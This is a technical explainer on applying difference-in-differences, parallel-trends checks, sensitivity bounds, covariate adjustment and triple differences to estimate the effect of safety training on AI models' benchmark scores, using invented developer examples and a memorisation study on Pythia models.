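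If the training had added a steady 4 points in every generation, C would have been a good comparison for D. The problem arises only when the effect changes over time, but the effect of safety training very likely will, because developers keep revising the training and the models keep getting more capable. If the effect shrinks as models improve, the error is reversed and D's result is too high.

The regression weights each group by when it adopts the training as well as by how many models it contains. Groups that adopt near the middle of the period studied get more weight than those that adopt near either end. Adding a few more generations to the data can therefore change the estimate even if the training has not changed.

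Goodman-Bacon's main example is a study of whether easier divorce reduced suicide among women in the United States, where states changed their laws in different years. The regression estimate was about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. The effect had grown over time, and more than a third of the estimate's weight came from comparisons between states that changed their laws at different times.

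Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by never using an already-treated unit as a comparison. They group units by the date of first treatment and, for each group and period, estimate ATT(g, t), the average effect in period t on the units first treated in period g. For example, in *Medicaid Analysis Solution in R*, a worked exercise on US health insurance, ATT(2014, 2015) is the effect in 2015 on states that joined the programme in 2014.

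For the three developers, the calculations are

ATT(2, 2) = (59 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 4 points

ATT(2, 3) = (70 − 50) − (60 − 50) = 10 points

ATT(3, 3) = (64 − 55) − (60 − 55) = 4 points

Each calculation starts from the last generation before the developer adopted the training. The comparison for ATT(2, 2) can be D, E or both, since neither had adopted it by generation 2. The other two calculations need E as the comparison. All three answers are right because the example was built with parallel trends. With real models, the method still assumes parallel trends, and the assumption must hold for every group and period.

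Real data can produce dozens of these effects, so analysts usually summarise them. Callaway's *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes an overall average that first averages each unit's effects over the periods since its treatment began, then averages the results across units. C's average is 7 points and D's is 4, so the overall average is 5.5. Averaging the three effects directly gives 6, because two of them come from C. Either average is defensible if the analyst says which one it is. An event study instead groups the effects by time since adoption. Here it gives 4 points in the first generation and 10 in the second, which is more informative than either average because it shows the training improving.

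Without developer E, only ATT(2, 2) could be estimated, because every remaining developer would have the training by generation 3, leaving no untreated models for comparison. *Beyond Parallel Trends* notes that the pool of untreated groups may shrink as more groups adopt a treatment. It could shrink very quickly in AI, where a handful of companies make the leading models and a useful method can spread between them within a generation or two. Analysts may have only a short time to measure a new kind of safety training, and the later, possibly larger effects may be impossible to measure this way.

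### Difference in differences inside a training run

No published study seems to use difference in differences to measure the effect of safety training on benchmark scores. König and colleagues say that studies of existing models make surprisingly little use of methods for removing confounding, and suspect that this is partly because data about training is lacking. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) is the closest application of difference in differences to language models. It uses the method within individual training runs to measure how much models memorise.

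"Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles" defines memorisation as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. A high score alone doesn't demonstrate memorisation, since a good model can predict a simple sentence it has never seen. Measuring memorisation therefore requires an estimate of how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it, which can't be observed directly.

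The units are passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trains on its data in small batches, so different passages receive the treatment at different steps. Passages held out of training are the comparison group. The outcome is a passage's log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the passage better. Developers of open models sometimes publish copies saved during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can measure the same passages at several points in training.

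Write Ȳ_c(g) for the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of passages that the model trained on at step g, and Ȳ_c(∞) for the average of passages it never trained on. The estimate is

memorisation = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

Suppose the average for one set of passages rises by 60 units from the checkpoint just before the model trains on them to a later checkpoint, while the average for the held-out passages rises by 50. The model's general improvement at predicting text accounts for 50 of the 60 units, and the other 10 are memorisation.

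Lesci and colleagues could have compared the trained and held-out passages at a single checkpoint instead. That requires the two sets to be alike, and they may not be if, for example, someone has removed duplicates only from the training text. Difference in differences allows one set to be harder to predict, as long as the model's predictions would have improved equally on both if it hadn't trained on either. Under mild conditions, its estimate is also less noisy.

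The method also assumes that a passage has no effect on a model before the model trains on it. This assumption is easier to accept here than in a comparison of two generations of a commercial model, because the training data record exactly when the model trained on each passage. An earlier duplicate would still break the assumption, but Lesci and colleagues reduced that risk by using models trained on deduplicated text.

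They studied the eight Pythia models, the smallest with 70 million parameters, all trained on the same text. Their data covered 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in training. Because published checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they treated the passages used between two consecutive checkpoints as one group. The groups were treated at different times, so they used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method.

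Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect of training on a passage was strongest early in the run and tended to follow the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. But models had often forgotten those early passages by the end of the first pass through the data, and they remembered the last ones best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates overwrite what the model learned before, while the small updates near the end preserve more of it. A developer who has to include text that the model shouldn't memorise could therefore put it early in training.

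The pattern was similar across model sizes, so memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model was a good guide to memorisation in the 12-billion one. These results come from one family of models trained on English text. They also conflict with an earlier study of the same models, which found that the position of a passage in training made no difference. Lesci and colleagues think different measures and statistical methods may explain the disagreement.

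König and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that training a model on one passage changes the parameters it uses to predict all the others. If training on a news report about an election also helps with a held-out report on the same election, the subtraction removes this spillover, and the estimate captures only what the model learned about the trained passage in particular. That is close to the everyday meaning of memorisation, so the bias may be small here, although passages that resemble each other could still distort the result.

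Using requests that will be trained on later as the comparison group would probably fail for safety training. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests about weapons first and requests about drugs later, and uses the drug requests as the comparison group until then. If the first stage raises the safety score by 12 points on weapons and 9 points on drugs, difference in differences gives an effect of 3 points, although the training improved both. Good safety training is supposed to carry over to requests it didn't cover, so the better it works, the more this design would underestimate its effect. Models from separate developers don't share parameters, which limits spillover between them, but they also have less in common, so parallel trends are harder to assume.

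## Checking the parallel-trends assumption when capabilities grow unevenly

The estimate of 8 points for developer A is right only if A's score would have risen by 10 points without the safety training, as B's did. That is doubtful if A's models were gaining capability faster than B's, because on a benchmark where more capable models do better, A would have gained more than B even without the training.

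### The bias from capability growth

Write k for the capability slope and ΔC for the rise in the capability index that a developer would have had without the new safety training. Write u for the points that every other cause adds to the safety score, such as better preparation for the test. A's change without the training is then

A₁(∅) − A₀(∅) = k_A × ΔC_A + u_A

and B's change has the same form. If the other causes add equally to both scores, subtracting B's change from A's leaves

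bias = k_A × ΔC_A − k_B × ΔC_B

Suppose the slope is 1.2 for both developers, A's index rises by 12 and B's by 7, and both scores gain 1.6 points from other causes.

| Source of the change | A without the training | B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.2 × 12 = 14.4 | 1.2 × 7 = 8.4 |
| Other causes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 16 points | 10 points |

Without the training, A's new model would have scored 76%. It scored 78%, so the training added 2 points. The other 6 points of the 8-point estimate came from A's faster capability growth. The four observed scores are the same as before.

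This example assumes that A's index would have risen by all 12 points without the safety training.

Real developers' models also improve by different amounts. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models gained about 4 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's gained about 1.5 between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. With a slope of 1.2, that 2.5-point difference would bias a comparison of the two developers by about 3 points.

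Equal capability growth doesn't guarantee parallel trends. If both indexes rose by 10 but A's slope was 1.5 and B's 0.9, capability would add 15 points to A's score and 9 to B's, and the bias would again be 6. A little algebra separates the two sources of error:

bias = average slope × (ΔC_A − ΔC_B) + average growth × (k_A − k_B)

The first part is zero when capabilities grow equally, and the second is zero when the slopes are equal. The two parts can also cancel, but an analyst can't count on that. For example, a rise of 12 index points at a slope of 0.7 adds 8.4 points, the same as B gets from 7 index points at a slope of 1.2.

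Slopes can differ because the same rise in the index might come mostly from reading comprehension at A, which helps a model recognize disguised requests, and mostly from mathematics at B. They can also differ because of the developers' existing safety training. A model that reliably refuses whatever it recognizes as harmful will become safer as it recognizes more, but one with little refusal training may recognize the same requests and answer them anyway.

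### Percentage points or log-odds

Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose that on a second benchmark A goes from 80% to 90% and B from 50% to 62%. In percentage points, the difference in differences is

(90 − 80) − (62 − 50) = −2

so the training appears to have done slight harm. But A halved its unsafe responses, from 20% to 10%, while B reduced its own by only about a quarter, from 50% to 38%.

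Log-odds give more credit for improvements of A's kind. For a share p of safe responses,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A's log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.20 and B's from 0 to 0.49. The difference in differences is now +0.32, so the training appears to have helped.

Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about what A's new model would have scored without the training. If A's score had risen by as many percentage points as B's, it would have been 92%. If it had risen by as much in log-odds, it would have been 86.7%. The actual score was 90%, so the estimated effect of the training is negative in percentage points but positive in log-odds.

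The choice of scale matters much less on the original benchmark, where A and B started only 5 points apart. If trends are parallel in log-odds rather than percentage points, A's new model would have scored 69.5% without the training instead of 70%, which raises the estimated effect from 8 points to 8.5.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the scale makes no difference. Let F(y) be the share of a group's models that would score y or less without the training. Parallel trends hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order if, and only if, for every score y,

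F(y) for A after − F(y) for A before = F(y) for B after − F(y) for B before

Here A and B stand for groups of treated and comparison models. The whole distribution of untreated scores has to change in the same way in both groups, which is a much stronger requirement than equal changes in the average. Roth and Sant'Anna show that this happens in essentially three cases:

- Chance, or something as good as chance, decides which units get the treatment.
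- Without the treatment, neither group's distribution of outcomes would change over time.
- Each group is a mixture, in which one part is as good as randomly assigned and the other part would not change.

None of these conditions describes commercial AI models well. Developers choose their own safety training, and scores change as capability grows. A mixture is possible in principle, but there is no obvious reason why models would divide that way. In their 2022 review, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and two colleagues expect the conditions to fail in most studies that use the method.

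Whether trends are parallel can still depend on whether benchmark scores are analyzed directly or as log-odds, even when each response is simply safe or unsafe. Roth and Sant'Anna show that when an outcome has only two values, parallel trends on one scale imply parallel trends on all of them, but this result concerns the numbers assigned to single responses. For example, an evaluator can count a safe response as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, or use 5 and 3, and reach the same conclusion. The result doesn't cover log-odds, which transform a model's whole score.

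With enough models, an analyst can sometimes prove that the scale matters. Suppose the share of comparison models scoring below 50% falls from 40% to 10%, while 20% of the treated models started below 50%. If both distributions would have changed equally without the training, the treated share would also have fallen by 30 percentage points, to −10%. A negative share is impossible, so the two distributions would not have changed equally.

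Roth and Sant'Anna ran this check on US minimum-wage increases. In the data from 2007 to 2015, the condition implied a negative number of workers earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour in the states that raised their minimum wage. In the data from 2010 to 2015, they found no clear contradiction. They warn that passing the check doesn't prove the scale is harmless. With only a handful of AI developers, the check would rarely detect a problem.

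An analyst who can't rely on any of the three cases needs a reason to believe in parallel trends on one particular scale. For capability growth, there is a fairly good argument for log-odds. If untreated scores follow the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for capability benchmarks, then

log-odds = s(C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s the curve's steepness. Each index point then adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. The slope in percentage points, however, is 100 × s × p(1 − p), which shrinks towards either end of the curve. With s = 0.05, an index point adds about 1.25 percentage points to a score of 50%, 0.8 to a score of 80% and 0.24 to a score of 95%. Equal capability growth would therefore produce parallel trends in log-odds, but not in percentage points unless the starting scores were similar.

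This argument depends on the curve being roughly right and equally steep for both developers. It may not be, particularly on a benchmark where the score depends on refusal habits as much as on capability. The analyst should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the other one too. If the two scales give effects with opposite signs, as on the second benchmark, and nothing else favours one scale, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the training helped.

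### Scores near 100%

When scores are compared in percentage points, the parallel-trends assumption can predict an impossible score. If A's old model scored 94% and B's score rose by 10 points, the assumption implies that A's new model would have scored 104% without the training. Even a perfect score would then give an estimated effect of −4 points.

Predictions made in log-odds never exceed 100%, but near the top of the scale, small differences in score become large differences in log-odds. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a model that goes from 5 unsafe responses to 2 gains 0.92 in log-odds, which is more than A gained on the original benchmark by going from 60% to 78%. A difference of three responses could easily come from luck or grading errors.

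A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts usually add a small amount to the counts of safe and unsafe responses. This amount is arbitrary but affects the result. For a model with 1,000 safe responses and no unsafe ones, adding 0.5 to each count gives log-odds of 7.6, while adding 0.1 gives 9.2.

Grading errors can also put the ceiling below 100%. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as unsafe, a model that always responds safely will score about 98%. A developer whose models are close to that level will seem to stop improving.

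Using harder items is a better solution than any transformation. Ideally, all four models score well away from 0% and 100%, since the two scales agree more closely in the middle of the range. Evaluators should select the items using other models' results, because discarding items after seeing how A and B did on them could introduce a new bias.

### Comparing earlier generations

An analyst can check whether A's and B's models improved at the same rate before the training began. Suppose A's old model was its third generation and its new model is its fourth, and evaluators have also run the same test on both developers' first two generations.

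| Generations | A | B | A's change minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 44% to 51% | 41% to 49% | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| 2 to 3 | 51% to 60% | 49% to 55% | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| 3 to 4, with A's new training | 60% to 78% | 55% to 65% | 18 − 10 = 8 |

In the first two rows, A did not yet have the new training, so any difference between A's change and B's change is a departure from parallel trends. These departures, −1 and 3 points, are smaller than the later difference of 8, which is mildly reassuring. If A had already been gaining 7 or 8 points more than B in each generation, the analyst would have little reason to credit the new training with the latest difference.

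Economists usually run a formal version of this check, called a pre-trends test. They compute a confidence interval for each departure from parallel trends before safety training, and the study passes if every interval includes zero.

The table above may be hard to fill in for AI models because developers withdraw old models, and a benchmark that suits the newest generation may be far too difficult for one from three years earlier. Developers may also have changed their safety training between the earlier generations. A departure from parallel trends might then come from that older safety training and have little to do with what would have happened in the latest generation.

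### Why passing the test proves little

A comparison can pass a parallel-trends test because the data are too noisy to show that the trends differed. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, a difference built from four scores has a standard error of 2 points, and the test rejects parallel trends only for a measured difference in trends larger than about 3.9 points. If A had been gaining 3 points more than B in every generation, a test of one earlier interval would detect this only about 32% of the time. The comparison would usually pass, even though 3 of the estimated 8 points came from the earlier trend.

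Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), showed that low power is a problem in published economics. Roth found 70 papers in three leading journals that used graphs to inspect earlier trends, and 12 had suitable data. For each of the 12, Roth calculated how steep a steady difference in trends would have to be for the test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, that difference produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the usual 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Even differences that the test would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the estimated effect.

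A simple case in the same paper shows why. Suppose a treatment has no effect, the difference in trends is steady, and there is one period before the treatment and one after, measured equally well. The difference in trends is then as large after the treatment as before it. If the pre-treatment test misses this difference half the time, the analyst will still find a "significant" effect half the time, ten times as often as a 95% interval should allow.

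Reporting only the comparisons that pass can make the bias worse. The score of A's old model enters both the earlier comparison and the later one. If that score is too low by chance, A's earlier gain over B looks smaller, so the comparison is more likely to pass, and A's later gain looks larger.

With the standard errors above and a steady departure of 3 points from parallel trends, the average bias is 3 points across all comparisons but about 3.5 among those that pass the check. Roth proved that the average bias is always larger among comparisons that pass when the gap between the trends keeps moving in one direction and the measurement errors are equally large in every period. In the calculations based on the 12 papers, the extra bias in the first period after treatment was sometimes as large as the original bias.

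The test can still help a whole field by removing some of the worst studies, but the average bias of those that remain may not fall. Suppose half of all comparisons have a steady departure of 3 points and the rest have none, so the average bias without a test is 1.5 points. About 68% of the biased comparisons and 95% of the unbiased ones pass, yet the average bias among those that pass is still about 1.5, because the biased comparisons that pass have a larger average bias than biased comparisons overall. If nine in ten comparisons had the departure, requiring a pass would raise the average bias from 2.7 to about 3.1.

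Roth concludes that screening works worst when the test has little power or when most designs are poor to begin with. Comparisons of AI developers may well have both problems, since they cover few model generations and capabilities often grow unevenly.

The test is also poor at detecting a gap that widens quickly, because the gap may be tiny before the treatment and large afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capability has grown faster since about 2024, and a developer's own growth can jump in the same generation as its safety training changes. The two may be linked, since a developer may decide that a new model needs stronger safety training because its pretraining run was far larger. If A's and B's indexes had risen in step through the first three generations, their earlier safety scores could have matched perfectly, and A's later jump would still have caused a bias of 6 points.

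Adding older model generations won't necessarily solve this. Roth gives the example of a COVID-19 case study, where parallel trends in the years before 2019 would be of little use. Similarly, two developers' chatbots may have improved at the same rate in 2023, but that is weak evidence about models that reason at length in 2026.

Roth and Sant'Anna note that parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel later ones. Earlier trends can look parallel on several scales when the later trends are parallel on only some of them, so finding parallel earlier trends doesn't settle whether to measure scores in percentage points or log-odds.

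### Bounding the departure from parallel trends

The departure from parallel trends after treatment is unlikely to be exactly zero, so it is more useful to ask how large it could reasonably be. Let δ be the difference between the trends the two groups would have had without treatment, which is the error in the estimate. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) lets the analyst limit δ, using the departures before treatment as a guide, and calculate every effect consistent with that limit.

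Their *relative magnitudes* bound allows the later departure between consecutive periods to be at most M̄ times the largest earlier one. The largest departure in A's earlier record was 3 points, so δ lies between −3M̄ and +3M̄, and

8 − 3M̄ ≤ effect ≤ 8 + 3M̄

| M̄ | Departure allowed | Effect of A's training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8 points |
| 1 | As large as the largest earlier one | 5 to 11 points |
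| 2 | Twice as large | 2 to 14 points |
| 2.7 | About 8 points | About 0 to 16 points |

The last row gives the *breakdown value*, the point at which the conclusion no longer holds. Someone who believes the training had no effect has to argue that the latest departure from parallel trends was at least 2.7 times as large as any earlier one.

These ranges don't include sampling error, which would widen them and lower the breakdown value. Rambachan and Roth's HonestDiD package calculates intervals that allow for this error in both the estimate and the earlier departures. If the chosen limit on δ is correct, the intervals contain the true effect at least 95% of the time.

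The package's main example is the expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the expansion's first year, the interval for the increase in insurance coverage is 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points at M̄ = 1. At M̄ = 2, it widens to −0.1 to 8.8 points, which includes zero, so the breakdown value is about 2.

Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural starting point when the numbers of periods before and after the treatment are similar, but it would be too optimistic for A. In the capability example, the true effect was 2 points, which is outside the range of 5 to 11 and at the bottom of the range of 2 to 14. The earlier departures were a poor guide because A's capability had not yet pulled ahead of B's. An analyst who can see that A's index rose by 12 and B's by 7 should allow for a larger departure than before.

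Knowing the direction of the bias can narrow the range. If A's capability grew faster, more capable models score higher on the benchmark, and nothing else favours B, then δ is probably positive. If it is, the true effect is at most 8 points, and the range at M̄ = 2 shrinks from 2 to 14 down to 2 to 8. Rambachan and Roth allow for restrictions of this kind, for example when a second policy with a known direction of effect starts at the same time as the one under study.

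The ranges widen with each generation an analyst follows, because each can add a new departure from parallel trends. At M̄ = 1, the difference in trends could reach 6 points after two generations and 9 after three.

#### Smoothness and other limits

A different bound, the *smoothness* bound, suits cases in which one developer has been pulling ahead gradually. It assumes that the gap between the developers continues in roughly a straight line, and it lets the slope change by at most M points from one period to the next. A gained 3 points on B in the last period before the training, so a straight line implies that A would have gained another 3 without it. The effect would then be 5 points, or between 5 − M and 5 + M if the slope can change.

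The departures went from −1 to 3, a change of 4 points, so an M below 4 is inconsistent with the earlier data unless measurement error explains the change. With M = 4, the effect is between 1 and 9 points.

*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) argues that extending the line to get a single estimate is reasonable when the earlier gaps fit the line well, and that the bounds are better otherwise. A's record of −1 and 3 is too short and uneven to justify a single estimate.

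The relative magnitudes bound can also create false confidence. If the largest earlier departure had been 0.5 points, allowing for twice that would give a range of 7 to 9, even if A's capability had jumped in the latest generation. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the earlier trends are exactly parallel, so the bound allows for no departure even though the later trends are not parallel.

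*Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) therefore recommends a fixed limit that the researcher chooses independently of the earlier departures. The capability-bias formula is one way to choose it. If the slope is the same for A and B and could plausibly be as high as 1.5, a 5-point difference in capability growth could account for up to 7.5 points. The effect would then be between 0.5 and 8 points, assuming capability is the only cause of the departure. If the limit is too small, the true effect may lie outside the range.

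An analyst might also want to give recent generations more weight. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the relative magnitudes bound so that each earlier period has its own weight. This makes sense for A and B if their third generations resemble the newest models much more closely than their first generations do. But the weights affect the range, so the analyst should choose them before calculating it.

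### Evidence that would make the assumption credible

The most direct evidence would come from a comparison developer whose capability index rose by about as much as A's over the same period. The two developers should also have made similar gains in the skills the benchmark depends on, such as reading comprehension for disguised requests. Their old models should have similar safety scores and safety training, because their capability slopes are then more likely to match.

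Choosing a benchmark with a shallow capability slope reduces the bias. If each point on the capability index adds only 0.1 points to the safety score, A's extra 5 points of capability growth bias the estimate by only half a point. A low correlation with capability (below 40%, for Ren and colleagues) does not guarantee a shallow slope.

A long record of earlier generations would help too. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, argues that ten extra periods of earlier data are reassuring mainly because they give a difference in trends more chances to appear. For AI, the most useful earlier generations are those in which one developer's capability jumped and the other's didn't. If the two safety scores still moved together, capability probably has little effect on the benchmark. Ten generations of smooth, equal growth would be weaker evidence of what happens when growth becomes unequal.

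An analyst can also check for this bias using a score that the safety training shouldn't affect. Roth describes a related method, which uses a variable that the confounders influence but the treatment doesn't. This could be a score on harmless questions that require the same careful reading as the disguised requests. If A gained 5 points more than B on those questions, faster growth in reading skill was probably also helping A pull ahead on the safety benchmark. If the gains were equal, that growth is a less likely explanation for the 8 points. This check fails if the safety training improved the model's reading.

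Finally, the plausibility of parallel trends depends on why A introduced the training when it did. If A added it because a law took effect on a fixed date, the timing probably had little to do with how well the new model would otherwise have scored. If A was responding to poor test results or a jump in capability, the timing is a reason to doubt parallel trends. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing when they decided on the training, what test results they had seen by then, and how capable each model was before its safety training began.

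## Adjusting the estimate for capability growth

The difference-in-differences estimate for developer A's safety training is 8 points, but 6 of those came from A's faster capability growth. Bounds on the departure from parallel trends can allow for an error of that size. An analyst who knows how fast each developer's capability grew can also try to remove the error.

### Subtracting the expected gain

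The most direct way to account for capability growth is covariate adjustment. A covariate is a measured characteristic that may influence the outcome. Here, it is the rise in a developer's capability index. *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs*, a textbook chapter, describes a version called outcome regression. Using only the comparison developers, the analyst fits a line that predicts the change in safety score from the covariate. The analyst then uses the line to predict how much the treated developer's score would have changed without the treatment. The estimated effect is the actual change minus that prediction.

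Suppose four developers, including B, kept their safety training the same between generations.

| Developer | Rise in capability index | Rise in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 5.2 |
| G | 5 | 7.6 |
| B | 7 | 10.0 |
| H | 9 | 12.4 |

These invented scores lie exactly on a line with a capability slope of 1.2:

rise in safety score = 1.6 + 1.2 × rise in index

A's index rose by 12, so the line predicts a gain of 16 points, and the training accounts for the other 2 of A's 18. Correcting the earlier estimate gives the same answer:

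8 − 1.2 × (12 − 7) = 2 points

A has to be left out of the regression because including it would tilt the line towards A's 18 points and raise the slope to about 1.4. Some of the training's effect would then be counted as an effect of capability.

The adjusted method assumes that developers with equal capability growth would have had equal score gains without the new training. This is more plausible than assuming parallel trends for A and B, but it still fails if A prepared its new model for the test and the others didn't, or if A's slope differs from theirs. If A's slope were 1.5, its new model would have gained 19.6 points without the new training, which would mean the training slightly lowered its score.

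Undisclosed changes at the comparison developers can also distort the adjustment. If H had quietly strengthened its refusal training, its score would have risen by more than 12.4 points. The line would be too steep, and the adjustment would subtract too much from A. An analyst could also try an overall index, a reading score and a mathematics score, then keep whichever gives the preferred answer. *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* warns that covariate selection gives researchers considerable room to cherry-pick, so the analyst should choose the index before seeing the safety scores.

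### Errors in the index and a lack of similar developers

A capability index is an estimate, and random errors in it flatten the fitted slope. With enough developers,

fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the developers' true capability growth and E is the variance of the errors. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the true differences, E is a quarter of V and the slope comes out at 0.96 instead of 1.2. The adjustment then removes only 4.8 points, leaving an estimate of 3.2. More developers would make the flattened slope more precise without correcting it.

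An error in A's own index distorts the adjusted estimate more. If A's measured rise were 14 points when its true rise was 12, the adjusted estimate would be −0.4. An error that large is quite possible, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either way, and a rise depends on two such measurements.

The prediction for A also depends on the linear trend continuing from 9 to 12 points, because no comparison developer's index rose by more than 9. If each point above 9 added only 0.6 to the safety score, A's predicted gain without safety training would be 14.2 points and the estimated effect of the training would be 3.8. The results from the four comparison developers would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to test this assumption.

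The missing condition is what statisticians call overlap, or common support, which means that every treated unit has untreated units with similar covariates. König and colleagues point out that the data must include both treated and untreated models at each level of the covariates, not just some of each overall. If every developer whose index jumps by 12 points also adds safety training, perhaps because the jump worried it, there is no untreated developer to compare with A. Collecting data on more developers would help only if one of them had made a similar jump without the training.

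When there are dozens of developers on each side, the analyst can reweight the comparison group instead of fitting a line. Inverse probability weighting first estimates p, the probability that a developer with a given capability growth adopts the training, and then gives each comparison developer a weight of

p / (1 − p)

Comparison developers that resemble the treated ones get more weight. A comparison developer with p = 0.25 gets a weight of one third, and one with p = 0.75 gets a weight of 3. Poor overlap produces huge weights. At p = 0.95 the weight is 19, so a single unusual developer could determine the result. *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* gives an example in which p is 0.99991 and the weight exceeds 11,000.

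Doubly robust methods combine the weights with the regression and need only one of the two models to be right. This helps when the analyst is unsure about the shape of the regression line, but the analyst still has no data from the missing developers.

### Double machine learning

With more covariates, such as separate scores for reading, coding and mathematics, a straight line may be too simple. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning for many causal questions about language models. The analyst uses any flexible prediction model to predict both the outcome and the treatment from the covariates, then estimates the effect from the residuals, the parts the predictions failed to explain. In its simplest form,

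effect = Σ(T − p)(Y − m) / Σ(T − p)²

Here T is 1 for a developer that adopted the training and 0 for one that didn't, and p is the predicted probability of adoption. Y is the change in safety score, and m is the change predicted from the covariates alone.

Suppose that among developers whose index rose by 12, half adopted the training and gained 18 points, while the rest gained 16. Then the adoption rate p is 0.5 and the mean gain m is 17. Adopters have a treatment residual of +0.5 and a score residual of +1, while non-adopters have −0.5 and −1. The score residual is twice the treatment residual in both groups, so the estimated effect is 2 points.

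Predicting the treatment as well as the outcome makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the predictions. Frauen and colleagues call the two predictions *nuisance components*, because they are needed only to estimate the effect, and warn that errors in them can bias the estimate and invalidate its confidence interval. After each prediction is subtracted from its actual value, the remaining bias depends roughly on the product of the two prediction errors, so two fairly good predictions leave a small bias. Analysts usually also predict each unit with a model fitted to other units, so that a flexible model can't memorise the values it is predicting.

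The method works better on large logs than on comparisons of developers. Frauen and colleagues apply it to records of which model answered which query, and to people's votes between pairs of answers. There are far fewer developers to compare. König and colleagues note that the mixture of training data alone can have thousands of components, while few training runs are fully documented. Scoring each model on 1,000 more items wouldn't solve this problem, because the treatment varies between developers and there would still be only a handful of them.

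Double machine learning improves estimation, but it cannot make an effect identifiable when a confounder is unmeasured. If A secretly prepared its new model for the benchmark, the gain from that preparation stays in the residuals. Poor overlap is also a problem. When nearly every developer with large capability growth adopts the training, T − p is close to zero for most of them, and the estimate depends on the few that did not adopt it.

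### Capability measured after the training

The safety training may have affected A's 12-point rise, but the adjustment so far treats the two as unrelated. Public indexes test finished models, so their scores include any capability that the training added or removed. For this reason, *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* advises using only covariates measured before the treatment.

Suppose the training made A's new model slightly worse at general tasks and lowered its index by one point. Without the training, the index would have risen by 13.

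| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain predicted from the observed index | 1.6 + 1.2 × 12 | 16 |
| Adjusted estimate | 18 − 16 | 2 |
| Gain without the training | 1.6 + 1.2 × 13 | 17.2 |
| Total effect of the training | 18 − 17.2 | 0.8 |

The adjustment still returns 2 points, which is the effect at fixed capability. The total effect is only 0.8 points, because losing one point on the capability index lowered the model's safety benchmark score by 1.2 points. If the training had raised the index by one point instead, the total effect would be 3.2 points and the adjustment would again return 2.

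The 2 points can be wrong even as an estimate of the effect at fixed capability, because matching models on their final capability can make them differ in other ways. If two new models finish with the same index but one lost a point to safety training, that model must have been stronger before the training, perhaps because its developer had better data. If the better data also made the model safer in ways the index doesn't capture, the estimated effect of the training will include that extra safety.

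A could avoid both problems by running the general benchmarks on the last copy of the new model saved before safety training began. The base model is a poor substitute because it lacks the capability that later training adds, which was substantial for DeepSeek-R1. If A mixes safety examples with coding practice in the same run, no suitable copy exists.

Outsiders can at least report a range. If the training might have moved the index by up to one point in either direction, the total effect is between 0.8 and 3.2 points, before allowing for any other uncertainty. I think that range is more informative than the single figure of 2.

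### Triple differences

Another approach replaces the capability index with a benchmark that the safety training should not affect. Suppose evaluators use the harmless reading questions from the earlier check as a benchmark for all four models, and scores on it rise with capability at the same rate of 1.2 points per index point.

| Benchmark | A's gain | B's gain | A's gain minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
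| Safety | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Reading | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Difference between the benchmarks | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A gained 8 more points than B on the safety benchmark and 6 more on reading, which the safety training did not affect. If faster capability growth also gave A 6 points on the safety benchmark, the training accounts for the other 2. Economists call this method triple differences because it subtracts one difference in differences from another.

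Jonathan Gruber introduced the method in 1994 to study US state laws that made firms cover maternity benefits. According to *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs*, the wages of married women aged 20 to 40 fell by about 3.4% in states with the new laws and rose by 2.8% elsewhere, a difference of −6.2 points. Among older workers and single men, whom the laws were not expected to affect, the difference was −0.8 points. Subtracting this from −6.2 left an estimated effect of −5.4 points.

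Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) formally state the assumption behind triple differences in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*. A unit is treated only if it meets two conditions, such as living in a state with the law and belonging to the group the law covers. Here, the developer must have adopted the safety training, and the benchmark must be one the training can affect. Trends may differ between developers and between benchmarks, but without the training, the lead of the developer that adopted it over the one that didn't would have to grow by the same amount on both benchmarks.

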